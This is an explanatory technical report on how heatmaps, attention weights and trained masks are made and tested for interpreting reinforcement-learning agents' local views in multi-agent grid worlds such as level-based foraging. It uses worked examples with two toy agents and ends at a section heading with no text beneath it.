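# Heatmaps and masks over an agent's local view in multi-agent grid worlds: how they are made, read and tested

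## Agents in grid worlds and what a heatmap is meant to explain

A grid world is a simulated board of square cells on which software agents move one cell at a time. In a multi-agent grid world, several agents share the board and each learns by trial and error which moves earn reward, a process studied in multi-agent reinforcement learning. An agent often observes only part of the board. Its local observation, or view, is the small block of cells around it at the current time step, for example 5×5 cells with the agent in the middle.

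After training, the rule that turns an agent's views into moves is spread over the weights of a neural network, where nobody can simply read it. Heatmaps are one attempt to understand that rule. A heatmap scores each cell of the view for its supposed importance and colours the cell by its score. A food cell can be bright for several reasons, some of which have little to do with how the agent chooses its moves. Researchers often conclude from a bright food cell that the agent "looks at the food", which may be right but doesn't follow from the brightness alone.

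### Two collecting games

Level-based foraging is the better known of two collecting games for which researchers have drawn such maps. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes the open-source version. Food items are scattered over a square grid, and every agent and item has a level, which is a small whole number. An agent has six actions: stay put, step in one of four directions, or try to load an item in a neighbouring cell. Loading succeeds if the levels of all the agents trying to load the item at that moment add up to at least the item's level. A level-1 agent therefore cannot load a level-2 item alone but can load it together with another level-1 agent.

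Descriptions of this game differ on the "at least" condition, so it is worth checking before interpreting a map. The description of the original code, *lb foraging*, gives the condition as "equal to or higher", and InstaDeep's *Level-Based Foraging Environment*, a separate implementation, matches it. POSGGym's *Level Based Foraging*, the documentation of a later adaptation, gives it as "greater than", under which those two agents would fail.

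Only loading earns reward. For a loaded item, agent i receives

r_i = (food level × level of agent i) / (sum of all food levels × sum of the loading agents' levels).

Suppose the food on the board adds up to 4 levels and two level-1 agents load a level-2 item. Each gets 2 × 1 / (4 × 2) = 0.25. The normalisation makes the team's rewards sum to 1 once all the food is gone. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, the developers' own account from Agents Lab, explains that an agent has to balance easy food it can take alone against richer food that needs a partner. Some tasks, labelled "coop", contain only food that requires every agent at once. In either case, a teammate in the view can matter as much to a good move as the food does, which is one reason the claim "it looks at the food" could be false.

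The sight setting fixes how many cells an agent receives in each direction. Sight 1 means a 3×3 view and sight 2 a 5×5 view, according to *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One task in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts six agents and four food items on an 11×11 grid with 3×3 views, so each agent receives only 9 of 121 cells, and no agent can load any food alone. By contrast, the foraging variant in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives every agent the positions and levels of everything on the board. A reader therefore can't tell from the name "level-based foraging" alone whether there is a local view to colour.

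The objects collection game has simpler rules. Motokawa and Sugawara (2022) used it in *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise* to test DA3-X, a network whose attention weights they printed as heatmaps. Six agents move up, down, left or right on a board with walls, and an agent picks up an object by stepping onto its cell. The reward is +1 for picking up an object and −1 for bumping into a wall or another agent. A new object appears whenever an agent takes one, so the board always has 25, and an episode lasts 200 steps. Objects have no levels, and agents don't need help to collect them. Teammates matter as rivals for the same object and as obstacles.

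### How a view reaches the network

Suppose an agent is at the centre of its 5×5 view, with a level-2 food item two cells up and a level-1 teammate two cells to the left. Software can encode this scene for a network in two quite different forms.

In the grid form, the network receives several layers, or channels, each with one number per cell. POSGGym uses three: agent levels, food levels, and whether a cell is free or blocked. With sight 2, that makes 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 numbers. The food and agent layers are enough to describe the scene above. The food layer has a 2 in the middle of its top row, the agent layer has a 1 at the left end of its middle row, and every other entry in these two layers is 0, including the one for the agent's own cell.

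Motokawa and Sugawara also stack layers, but theirs record only presence. One layer marks other agents with a 1, another marks objects with a 1, and a third marks cells hidden by walls with a −1. For an experiment in which some teammates wandered uselessly, they gave each of the six agents its own layer, making eight in all, so that the network could tell teammates apart. The network could not have told them apart from a single three-layer view, and no heatmap over that view could show a preference for one teammate over another.

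The observation can instead be a list. In the version that Papoudakis and colleagues document, it holds a triplet (x, y, level) for each food item and then for each agent, with coordinates that start from the bottom left cell of the view. An item that is out of sight or already collected appears as (−1, −1, 0). Counting from 0, the food in the example becomes (2, 4, 2) and the teammate (0, 2, 1). In a task with two food items and two agents, the list has twelve numbers: these two triplets, one for the observing agent, and (−1, −1, 0) for the food it cannot see.

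Only the grid form lets scores be drawn directly as a heatmap. Each entry in a layer belongs to one fixed cell, so a method that scores entries also scores cells, and the only choice left is whether to show the layers separately or add them up. In the list form, the entries are coordinates and levels. A high score for the 4 in (2, 4, 2) would indicate that the food's vertical position in the view matters, but a vertical position alone doesn't pick out a single cell to colour.

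One can add up the three scores of a triplet and paint the total onto the cell at those coordinates. The result looks like a heatmap, but cells without food or agents have no entries and stay dark whatever the policy does, so a reader can't infer anything about the policy from their darkness. The triplet (−1, −1, 0) has no place on the map, although its score may be high because the absence of visible food can be a good reason to move on. Averages over many time steps are also hard to interpret, because in POSGGym's list form the food triplets can change order with the number of visible items and their positions, so the first triplet need not refer to the same item from one step to the next.

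### What a trained agent consists of

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines a policy as the function an agent uses to select actions or assign a probability to each. If the agent observes only part of the environment, the policy may use past observations as well as the current one.

Many methods derive a policy from action values. An action's value, or Q-value, is the network's estimate of the future reward from taking that action now. For example, Q(up) is the estimate for moving up. The network outputs one Q-value for each action, and the agent can take the action with the highest. Alternatively, the softmax function can turn the values into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each value and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Actions with higher values get higher probabilities, and every action keeps a probability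 above zero.

A single view often leaves out information the agent needs. In a foraging example from Albrecht and colleagues, the best move for a level-1 agent may be towards a level-1 item just outside its view on the left. The agent can make that move for the right reason only if it has kept some information from an earlier step when the item was visible. Recurrent networks keep such information in a hidden state, a set of numbers that the network carries from one time step to the next and updates with each new view. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the hidden state as an abstraction of the agent's history, and notes that policies without memory can be arbitrarily worse than policies with it, though they do well in some simpler problems. Two copies of the same recurrent agent can therefore receive identical views and move differently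 because their histories differ.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls centralised training with decentralised execution the dominant approach to cooperative tasks. During training, the procedure may use the full board and the actions of all the agents. After training, each agent acts on its own local information. A common form of this approach is value decomposition, which trains a team by combining the agents' separate action values into one team value. Papoudakis and colleagues benchmark two such methods, VDN and QMIX. VDN adds the values together. QMIX combines them with another network, which is constrained so that the team's best joint action still consists of each agent's own best action.

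An agent trained in this way has parts that do not run when it acts, such as the combining network in QMIX. A heatmap computed from such a part may describe how training worked or how the team value came about, but the agent chooses its move in a given view using its local network alone.

### Three questions behind one picture

A bright cell over the food can stand for three different facts.

A highlighted cell in a heatmap can mean that the cell contains food. This is a fact about the agent's view, and plotting the food layer shows it perfectly without any network.

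It can mean that the network has stored the food's position, so that its internal numbers, perhaps in the hidden state, contain enough information to work out where the food is. This does not yet show that the position affects the agent's behaviour. A network may store a teammate's position because it will be useful three steps later, or because part of the training rewarded it for reproducing its input, and still choose its present move without using that position.

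It can also mean that the action depends on the cell, so that the action values or probabilities would change if the cell held something else. People generally mean this when they say that an agent looks at something to decide. A map is faithful if its bright cells are the ones on which the policy's output depends.

It is easy to confuse what a network has stored with what its decisions depend on. *NA2Q* (Liu, Zhu and Chen, 2023), for instance, trains a mask over the agent's view partly to reconstruct the observation, and captions the highlighted cells as important for making decisions. The caption may still be correct, but it claims that decisions depend on those cells, whereas reconstruction bears on what the network has stored.

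Watching an agent move is not enough to show which parts of its view determine its actions. POSGGym's *Level Based Foraging* policy page lists several hand-written foraging policies, including H1 and H2. H1 always goes to the closest food in view, whatever its level. H2 goes to the visible food closest to the centre of the visible players. In many scenes both will walk to the same item, but moving a teammate can change H2's target and not H1's. A heatmap for H2 that highlighted only the food would therefore omit the players' positions, which also determine its target.

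### Two agents that differ only in what they use

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a trained network in advance, so it helps to have agents simple enough that it is beyond dispute. The agents here see the view above, with the level-2 food two cells up, the level-1 teammate two cells to the left, and 0 in every other entry. For brevity, they have only the four moves.

Agent F follows food. Its value for moving up is half the level of the food above it, and its other values are 0. Agent T follows teammates. Its value for moving left is the level of the teammate on its left, and its other values are 0.

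| | Q(up) | Q(left) | Q(down) | Q(right) | Most probable move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | up, 0.475 |
| Agent T | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | left, 0.475 |

The preferred move has value 1 and the other three have value 0, so the softmax gives the preferred move a probability of e / (e + 3) = 2.718 / 5.718 = 0.475 and each of the others about 0.175. The factor of one half in F's rule makes the two agents' preferences equally strong, so the size of their outputs cannot distinguish them in a map.

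In a task where loading food takes several agents, staying close to a partner is a reasonable way for T to be present when loading starts. If the partner heads for food, T will follow, and a recording of the episode could easily be mistaken for one of an agent that seeks food.

Both agents receive the same numbers. A faithful map for F has a bright food cell and a dark teammate cell, and a faithful map for T has the reverse. Any method that gives F and T the same map has therefore failed for at least one of them. Plotting the contents of the view fails this way, because it marks the food with a 2 and the teammate with a 1 for both agents. Someone who tried it only on F would see that the food is brightest and conclude that F responds to the food, which is correct only by luck. The same mistake is easy to make with trained foraging agents, because the reward comes from food and people expect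 the food to be bright.

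## Reading the attention weights inside the policy network

A plot of the view's contents looks the same for agents F and T because it leaves out the network. Attention weights come from inside the network, in policies that have an attention layer. This layer takes a weighted average over the cells of the view, and a cell's attention weight is its share in that average. The network computes these weights every time the agent moves, so a researcher only has to print them. The weights are part of the computation that leads to the action, but a cell with a large weight can still make little difference to the result.

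### How attention turns cells into weights

An attention layer operates on tokens, which are vectors (lists of numbers) of equal length. In a grid-world policy, each cell can supply one token. To make it, the network collects the cell's entries from all the layers of the view, multiplies them by a trained matrix, and adds a trained vector that depends only on the cell's position. Without this position vector, the layer could not distinguish food on the left from food on the right, because it averages over the tokens and an average does not depend on the order of its terms.

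Three more trained matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value vector. (The value vector has nothing to do with Q-values.) For a token with query q, the weight of cell j is

w_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d),

where k_j is the key of cell j, d is the length of the queries and keys, and the sum runs over all tokens. The product q · k_j / √d is the cell's score, and the formula is the same softmax that turns action values into probabilities. The token then receives the average Σ_j w_j v_j, in which v_j is the value vector of cell j. For all tokens at once, Motokawa and Sugawara (2023), in *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

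Suppose the food in a 5×5 view has a score of 3 and the other 24 cells have a score of 0. The food's weight is e³ / (e³ + 24) = 20.09 / 44.09 = 0.456, and every other cell gets 0.023. If a teammate then enters the view and its cell also scores 3, the food's weight drops to 20.09 / 63.17 = 0.318, although its score has not changed. Because the weights always sum to 1, a cell can dim from one time step to the next without becoming less important to the agent.

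Layers usually contain several heads, each of which computes its own weights with its own matrices. Each token also has its own query, so a 7×7 view yields 49 × 49 = 2,401 weights per head, and it isn't obvious which of them to show on a 49-cell map.

### DA3-X step by step

DA3-X, the network that Motokawa and Sugawara tested in the objects collection game, settles this with an extra token that stands for no cell. They call it the saliency vector. Training adjusts its numbers along with the rest of the network, and it enters the network with the same numbers whatever the agent sees. A 7×7 view then passes through four steps:

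1. The network turns the 49 cells into tokens and puts the saliency vector in front of them, which makes 50.
2. It adds a position vector to each token.
3. It passes the tokens through a transformer encoder, which consists of attention with four heads followed by a small fully connected network.
4. It drops the 49 cell tokens and passes only the updated saliency vector to the action head, the part that computes the action values.

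In symbols, with u for the saliency vector, yʲ for the contents of cell j, E for the matrix that turns contents into tokens and P for the position vectors:

h₀ = [u; y¹E; …; y⁴⁹E] + P, h_l = Encoder(h_{l−1}) for each layer l, Q = Head(final saliency vector).

Step 4 makes the weights easier to interpret because the action head receives information about the view only through the saliency vector. The relevant weights are therefore the 50 for that vector's query. One of these is on the saliency vector itself, and the heatmap shows the other 49, averaged over the four heads. These 49 can add up to much less than 1. Averaging can also hide a specialised head. For example, a cell with a weight of 0.4 in one head and 0 in the other three appears on the map as 0.1.

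The X in DA3-X stands for whichever learning algorithm supplies the action head. DA3-X extends MAT-DQN, an earlier network from the same researchers. MAT-DQN placed a transformer in front of a deep Q-network and produced attention heatmaps for agents on a cooperative patrol.

The equations have a consequence that is easy to miss. In the first encoder layer, the saliency vector knows nothing about the view yet, so its query is always the same. A cell's score can then depend only on the cell's own contents and position. Moving a teammate can change the food's share of the weight but not the food's score. Any judgement that combines cells, such as "this object is close but a teammate will reach it first", has to arise after the averaging. If there is a second encoder layer, the cell tokens have already exchanged information by the time it weighs them, and a bright token may carry something that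 came from a different cell. (DA6-X, a later version, feeds information such as the agent's position on the whole board into the saliency vector, so its query does vary.)

### A ring of noise with a known answer

In noisy versions of the game, agents with DA3-X performed better than agents that used the same learning methods without it. That is a good reason to use the architecture, but a policy that earns more reward can still produce a misleading heatmap.

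Motokawa and Sugawara tested the attention map in one experiment by surrounding the agent's 7×7 view with a ring of noise cells, which enlarged the input to 9×9. Random numbers can't help an agent find objects, so a successfully trained policy should ignore the 32 cells of the ring, and a faithful map should be dark there.

The ring cells received weights near 0.000. An even split across all 82 tokens (81 cells and the saliency vector) would have given the 32 ring cells 39% of the total weight. A plot of the view's contents would have failed this control because it would have shown the noise in the ring.

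The control shows only that the map can leave useless cells dark. A map that marked every object and agent, used or unused, would also pass, so the control can't establish whether the bright cells inside the ring affect the action.

A dark cell is also weaker evidence that the action doesn't depend on that cell when it lies elsewhere in the view than when it lies on the ring. An empty cell may have a weight near 0 now and a large one as soon as food appears in it. In that case the action does depend on the cell, because it would change if the cell held something else. The contents of the ring were random, so its low weights cannot be due to the cells being empty.

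### Four situations and an unexplained bright cell

Motokawa and Sugawara report the attention weights for four situations in their experiment with wandering teammates. In their 2023 paper, they sum up their earlier work as showing that agents selectively identify the teammates worth coordinating with.

To judge such a map, a reader needs to know the even share, which is the weight each cell would get if attention were spread evenly. The 2022 paper doesn't state the view size for this experiment, but the even share would be 1/50 = 0.02 with a 7×7 view and 1/82 ≈ 0.012 with a 9×9 view. A weight of 0.1 is at least five times the even share in both cases, though it looks small on a scale from 0 to 1.

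The cell directly above the agent received a weight between 0.099 and 0.118 in all four situations, about as much as cells with real objects in them. The paper doesn't explain why. The weight might help the agent check for collisions, but then all four neighbouring cells should be bright, because the agent can move in any of the four directions. Under the equations, it's also possible that the trained position vector for that cell happens to match the saliency vector's query. The cell would then have a high score whatever it contained, and its weight would vary a little as the other cells' scores changed. The narrow range of the weights fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A simple test would be to change the cell's contents while keeping the rest of the view fixed. If neither the weight nor the action values changed, the brightness would not depend on what is in the cell.

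In situation 2, the agent went to the object with the lower weight, so someone using the heatmap to predict the move would have been wrong. The weights may still have mattered, because an attention weight has no sign. An object may get a large weight because it is a reason to go there, or because its surroundings are a reason to go somewhere else.

### Why a large weight can have a small effect

A small calculation separates weight from effect. Suppose three cells have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the action head simply adds up what their value vectors contribute to Q(up). At full weight these contributions would be 0, 2 and 0.5:

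Q(up) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The second cell supplies 0.6 of the 0.65, or 92%. The heatmap shows the cell that supplies nothing as the brightest.

That brightest cell can still affect the result indirectly, by taking weight from the others. If we remove its token, the softmax divides its share between the other two, whose weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and Q(up) rises to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.625. A reader can't tell from the weight of 0.6 that the first cell contributes nothing in favour of moving up, or that its presence lowers Q(up).

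Agents F and T can have identical attention maps even though they use different information. Both can place a weight of 0.4 on the cell two above and 0.4 on the cell two to the left, based on position alone, and divide the remaining 0.2 in the same way among cells whose value vectors are zero. In F, the value vector of the upper cell adds 1.25 to Q(up) per food level, so Q(up) = 0.4 × 1.25 × 2 = 1. In T, the value vector of the left cell adds 2.5 to Q(left) per teammate level, so Q(left) = 0.4 × 2.5 × 1 = 1. These are the rules that defined F and T for this view. Anyone who saw only the maps would say that both agents use food and teammates, although F ignores teammates and T ignores food.

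Multiplying each weight by the cell's contribution to the chosen action corrects the map in this example, which would then show 1 on the food for F and 1 on the teammate for T. The correction is exact only if everything after the attention layer is additive. In DA3-X, the attention layer is followed by a fully connected network, where one cell's contribution can depend on what the other cells contain.

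### Weight that goes nowhere in particular

Trained networks sometimes put large weights on tokens that contribute little. A head's weights must add up to 1, so it has to place them somewhere even when no token is useful. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named the tokens that absorb this weight "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), after finding that language models put a great deal of weight on the first few tokens of a text even when those tokens mean little. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that this pattern is useful because it stops the layers from mixing tokens too much.

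Images are closer to grid worlds. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that large image models produced bright spots in their attention maps on uninformative background patches. The models were using those patches to store information about the whole image. Giving the models a few extra tokens removed most of the spots.

An empty floor cell in a grid world could also act as an attention sink, and the cell above the agent in the DA3-X maps is a candidate. However, DA3-X's saliency vector is a spare token that could absorb unneeded weight instead. Nobody appears to have tested foraging or object-collecting agents for sinks. Such a test would not be hard, because a sink keeps a high weight across many different views while its value vector contributes little to any action. Publishing the weight on the saliency vector, which the 49-cell heatmap leaves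 out, would also help.

### Is attention an explanation?

Language researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a network's predictions before grid-world researchers took up the method, and Motokawa and Sugawara (2023), in *eDA3-X*, cite both sides. Jain and Wallace opened the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained recurrent networks with attention on tasks such as classifying texts and answering questions. The attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when the word was left out. Jain and Wallace then kept each trained network fixed, searched for very different weights that would produce nearly the same prediction, and often found them. They argued that if two contradictory heatmaps go with the same output, neither can be called the reason for it.

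Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Their main objection was that a network computes its weights for every text with the same parameters, which are learned together with the rest of the network, so a set of weights invented for one example doesn't describe any network that could exist. A fair challenge would need a complete second network that consistently produced different weights and the same predictions. They trained such networks and found this harder than the original result had suggested. They also fed the original and the artificial weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. The original weights helped this model more, so they contained real information about the task.

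The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they apply different standards. Jain and Wallace require the weights to be the only explanation compatible with the output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that there may be several and ask whether the weights are one of them. The stricter standard is the relevant one for a map over an agent's view, because "the agent went up because of the food" is supposed to exclude "the agent went up because of the teammate". The identical maps of F and T show that attention weights alone can't exclude it.

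One advantage of DA3-X over the networks in that dispute is that each cell's token in its first layer contains only that cell, so shifting weight changes what the action head receives. In a recurrent text model, each word's token already contains information about its neighbours, so shifting weight from one word to the next may change little. One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's checks, replacing the learned weights with equal ones and retraining the rest of the network, would be easy to apply to DA3-X. If the agent then collects no fewer objects, the learned weights weren't needed and there is little point in interpreting them.

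### Two trials of the same architecture

Some of the best evidence for attention maps comes from video games. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, trained agents on Atari games with an attention bottleneck. The policy received information about the current frame only through four weighted averages over a 27 × 20 grid. A recurrent network produced the four queries from its hidden state, so the agent's history determined what it searched for.

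They compared the attention maps with perturbation scores, which measure how much blurring a small patch of the frame changes the policy's output. In the Ms. Pac-Man example they show, the two kinds of map corresponded well. One attention head's map matched the patches that affected the choice of action, and another's matched those that affected the estimate of future reward. They judged the match by eye and did not compute a correlation over many frames.

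In a second check, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a certain fraction of the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and let the agent play. If the largest weight is 0.2 and the fraction is 0.1, for example, every location below 0.02 drops out. In four games, the scores did not get worse for fractions up to 0.1, so the agents weren't relying on many faint locations that look black on a heatmap. The check doesn't establish that each bright location mattered, because a bright sink would also survive the cut-off.

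Mott and colleagues also tested a variant of their agent that replaced the queries from the hidden state with trained constants, much like the saliency vector in DA3-X's first layer. Over seven games, the median score fell from 541.1% to 274.7% of the human level. The variant did worse in six games and better in Seaquest, where enemies appear in a very regular pattern. Small grid worlds may be regular enough for constant queries to suffice, but the resulting maps can't show an agent searching for different things at different moments.

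George (2021), in *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, rebuilt the architecture and got a different result. The rebuilt agent learned only one of four games properly, the driving game Enduro. Its attention maps, especially their brightest regions, stayed mostly static while the road and the other cars moved. Perturbation maps of the same agent followed the oncoming cars and the curve of the road, so the agent was clearly reacting to things that its attention map did not pick out.

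Training may account for part of the difference. George trained the Enduro agent for 30 million steps, whereas Mott and colleagues used 2 billion when they compared variants of their agent. The architecture may also contribute. In both versions, several convolutional layers process the frame before attention does, and they can carry information about a car to neighbouring places on the grid. An attention head that always reads the same place may then receive different information as the cars move. The agent could therefore respond to the cars even if its attention map stayed static, but the map would not show where on the screen the information came from. DA3-X avoids this problem in its first layer because each token starts as a single cell.

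The colouring can mislead as well. George rescaled each head's weights so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. This is common practice and makes patterns easier to see, but if a head's weights range only from 0.019 to 0.021, those two values still land at opposite ends of the colour scale. A head with nearly uniform weights can therefore show as much contrast as one that puts nearly all its weight on one cell.

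The agreement that Mott and colleagues found therefore holds for their trained agents and doesn't transfer to another agent with the same layers. Researchers have often made claims based on such maps without this kind of check. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists several such claims from Mott and colleagues, including that agents set up "trip-wires" that trigger an action when a ball crosses them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a finding that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of interpretability claims. Its own method compares several kinds of map and relates them to behaviour in controlled experiments.

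### Masks inside the network

In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) use a network that computes a number between 0 and 1 for each location with a sigmoid function, then multiplies its internal features at that location by the number. The numbers don't have to share a fixed total, so several locations can be fully bright together, and a new teammate doesn't automatically dim the food. The network has one such mask for choosing actions and another for estimating future reward. Both multiply internal features, whereas "mask" in this report usually means one that multiplies the observation itself.

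Itaya and colleagues tested the action mask by inverting it, so that 0.9 became 0.1 and vice versa. They report that mean scores fell by more than 90% in all six Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man the mean fell from 5,314.1 to 194.4, below the 247.8 scored by an agent that moves at random. In Fishing Derby it fell from 34.3 to −74.7, a clear drop, though a percentage means little when scores can be negative.

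The test shows that the network depends on its mask, but it is weaker evidence that the bright places contain the reasons for the action. Inversion makes some features nine times as strong and others a ninth as strong. The later layers never received such features in training, and they might fail after any distortion of that size. Shuffling the mask's values among locations would be a useful comparison. If shuffling lowered scores as much as inversion did, the size of the disturbance could explain the drop.

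Another of their experiments shows that a region the mask leaves dark can still affect what the agent does. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface when its oxygen runs low. Itaya and colleagues pasted a full oxygen gauge into the frames while the agent was on its way up. The mask for actions left the gauge dark, but two frames later the agent turned round and dived. A full gauge is a reason not to surface, and the network may use it to set the mask's brightness there, in which case the darkness is part of the network's response. Foraging agents could likewise respond to a cell being free of teammates even though the mask leaves that cell dark.

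### One map per layer, or one weight per teammate

The tokens determine what an attention map can distinguish. In DA3-X, a token combines all the layers of a cell, so one weight covers objects, agents and walls together. A bright empty cell might matter because it has no wall, because no teammate stands there, or because of its position alone. With *eDA3-X*, Motokawa and Sugawara introduced separate positional attention maps for the individual channels, which show whether the weight falls on the agent layer or the object layer. Within each layer, however, a cell's weight still does not measure its effect.

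If observations are lists, one could make each (x, y, level) triplet a token. Each food item or teammate would then have a single weight, with no need to divide importance between a coordinate and a level.

Some recent multi-agent work uses much coarser tokens. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) turns each agent's entire observation into one token, and the policy chooses every agent's action from all the observations together. The weights can suggest which teammate's observation fed into an action, but they can't be drawn over cells, and they don't describe an agent that acts on its local view alone.

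*Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (2021) produces an attention map over the environment for each agent and gives agents an incentive during training to match their teammates' maps. When a food cell is bright in two such agents' maps, the incentive may be the reason. An agent can earn it by putting weight where its teammates do, whether or not the information there affects its next move.

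### When to choose attention weights

Attention weights are most suitable for a researcher who hasn't trained the agent yet and can choose its architecture. The maps then require no extra computation, and the researcher can collect them for every step of every episode. In a small grid world, DA3-X is a sensible model to follow, with one token per cell and a single vector that carries all the information to the action head. A single encoder layer is preferable, so that tokens don't mix before the layer whose weights form the map.

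Attention weights are a poor choice for explaining an existing policy that has no attention layer. Adding one requires retraining, and the resulting map describes the new agent, which may have learned a different strategy from the original.

Researchers who publish such maps should give the weights as numbers, separately for each head, along with the even share and the weight on any token that isn't a cell. Adding a ring of noise before training takes little work. Researchers should also change the contents of the cells that support the main claim and record how the action values change. If the claim is that an agent heads for food, a good pair of views to start with is one like situation 2, where the brighter object isn't the agent's target.

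## Training a mask that keeps the agent's action unchanged

If a trained policy has no attention layer, researchers can leave it unchanged and train a second network to produce a mask for each view. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls explanations made after the agent's training "post-hoc". The main example here is the self-supervised interpretable network (SSINet) from *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020). The agents in that paper played Atari games and drove a simulated car, but the method carries over directly to grid views.

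### Two requirements in one loss

Shi and colleagues require that the policy act nearly the same on the masked view as on the full one, and that the mask keep as little of the view as possible. Both requirements are needed, because a mask of all ones would satisfy the first and a mask of all zeros would satisfy the second.

Write s for the view, m for its mask, and π(s) for the policy's output, which consists of action probabilities in a game with separate actions and of speed and steering in the driving task. Training minimises

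L = Σ [ ½ ‖π(m ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α ‖m‖₁ ],

where the sum runs over a batch of views and ⊙ multiplies every entry of the view by the mask number for its position. The squared term grows as the two outputs move apart. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's numbers, and α sets the price of brightness. Nothing in the loss rewards reproducing the view, unlike the training of the NA²Q mask.

### What training changes and what it leaves alone

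In the first stage, Shi and colleagues train an ordinary agent by reinforcement learning, without a mask. Its network has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a coarse map of features, and an action predictor, which turns that map into an action. They then run the trained agent and record 50,000 views with the actions it chose.

In the second stage, they freeze both parts and train only an added decoder. The decoder comes from U-Net, a network for dividing images into regions. It enlarges the coarse feature map to the size of the image, and a sigmoid function maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The frozen feature extractor supplies the decoder with features of the full view and also processes the masked view when the policy acts. Reusing it speeds up training and reduces overfitting.

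The policy is frozen during training, so the training signal passes back through it to the decoder without changing it. If the policy could change too, it might learn to act well on masked views, and the mask would then describe a different agent from the original.

The mask has one number per position, which multiplies all the layers at that position, so it can't separate food, agents and walls. An attention weight in DA3-X has the same limitation.

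### Results on Atari and in Duckietown

Shi and colleagues trained new policies on three Atari games, giving each policy only the pixels selected by one kind of map. The figures are game scores averaged over five training runs.

| Game | SSINet mask | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2755.42 | 1741.10 | 819.92 |
| Seaquest | 2356.67 | 1830.00 | 836.00 |
| Space Invaders | 740.45 | 562.92 | 297.73 |

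The pixels SSINet selected were clearly the most useful for learning the games. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the masks explain the original agent, because the new policies are different agents and could learn to play from pixels that the original ignored.

In the driving simulator Duckietown, the original agent trained on one map and then drove on ten. With the mask, it earned a higher average return on nine of them. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the mask keeps relevant information and filters out the rest. But if the masked agent drives better, it must be acting differently, so on those maps the mask fails the first requirement, that the agent's action stay unchanged. The original agent may have been reacting to grass and buildings that the mask removed, in which case a faithful mask would have kept them.

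To score masks, they marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line of the road by hand as the "true" features and everything else as background. Their two measures are

feature overlapping rate (FOR) = true feature area that the mask keeps / total true feature area,

background elimination rate (BER) = background area that the mask removes / total background area.

They then trained several masks for a single agent with different values of α and compared these measures with the masked agent's returns. On four maps, FOR alone had an R² (the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for) between 0.271 and 0.550, and BER alone never exceeded 0.086. The product FOR × BER had an R² between 0.504 and 0.760. So a masked agent drives well when the mask keeps the lines and removes most of the background.

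Neither measure tests faithfulness, since people decide what counts as a true feature. Suppose agent T follows teammates, but someone marks the food as the true feature in its 5×5 view. T's correct mask keeps only the teammate, so its FOR is 0 and its BER is 23/24 = 0.96. A mask that keeps only the food, which T ignores, scores a perfect 1 on both.

### The masks for agents F and T

The mask that minimizes the loss is correct for both agents. For F, removing the teammate leaves the action unchanged and makes the mask less bright, while removing the food makes all four moves equally likely, so the best mask keeps only the food cell. For T, the best mask keeps only the teammate. Plots of the view and attention weights could not guarantee that the two agents' maps would differ in this way.

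How bright the surviving cell is depends on α. If the mask number on the food is m, F receives a food level of 2m and its value for moving up is 0.5 × 2m = m. T's value for moving left is also m when m is the number on the teammate. Minimising the loss for the softmax probabilities gives the same result for both agents:

| α | Best mask number on the deciding cell | Probability of the preferred move |
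|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.445 |
| 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.342 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.250 |

The probability on the full view is 0.475. At α = 0.04, the value Shi and colleagues list for their main training, the deciding cell is less than half bright. When α is above about 0.056, the cell goes dark, although the agent depends on it just as much. 0.04 has no special meaning for a grid, but the example shows how narrow the useful range of α can be. Intermediate mask values also give the policy food levels it never saw in training, such as 0.88.

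Shi and colleagues use this sensitivity by raising α step by step and watching which regions stay in the mask longest. In the driving task, the inner sides of the lines stayed longer than the outer sides, and nearby lines stayed longer than distant ones. A series of masks is more informative than a single mask at one chosen α. Comparisons between agents need more care, because a policy whose output changes more sharply with its input will keep more of the view at the same α. Shi and colleagues attribute the weaker driving of agents trained with two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, to masks that let through more background, but some of the difference between the masks could come from the penalty.

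### Several masks for one action

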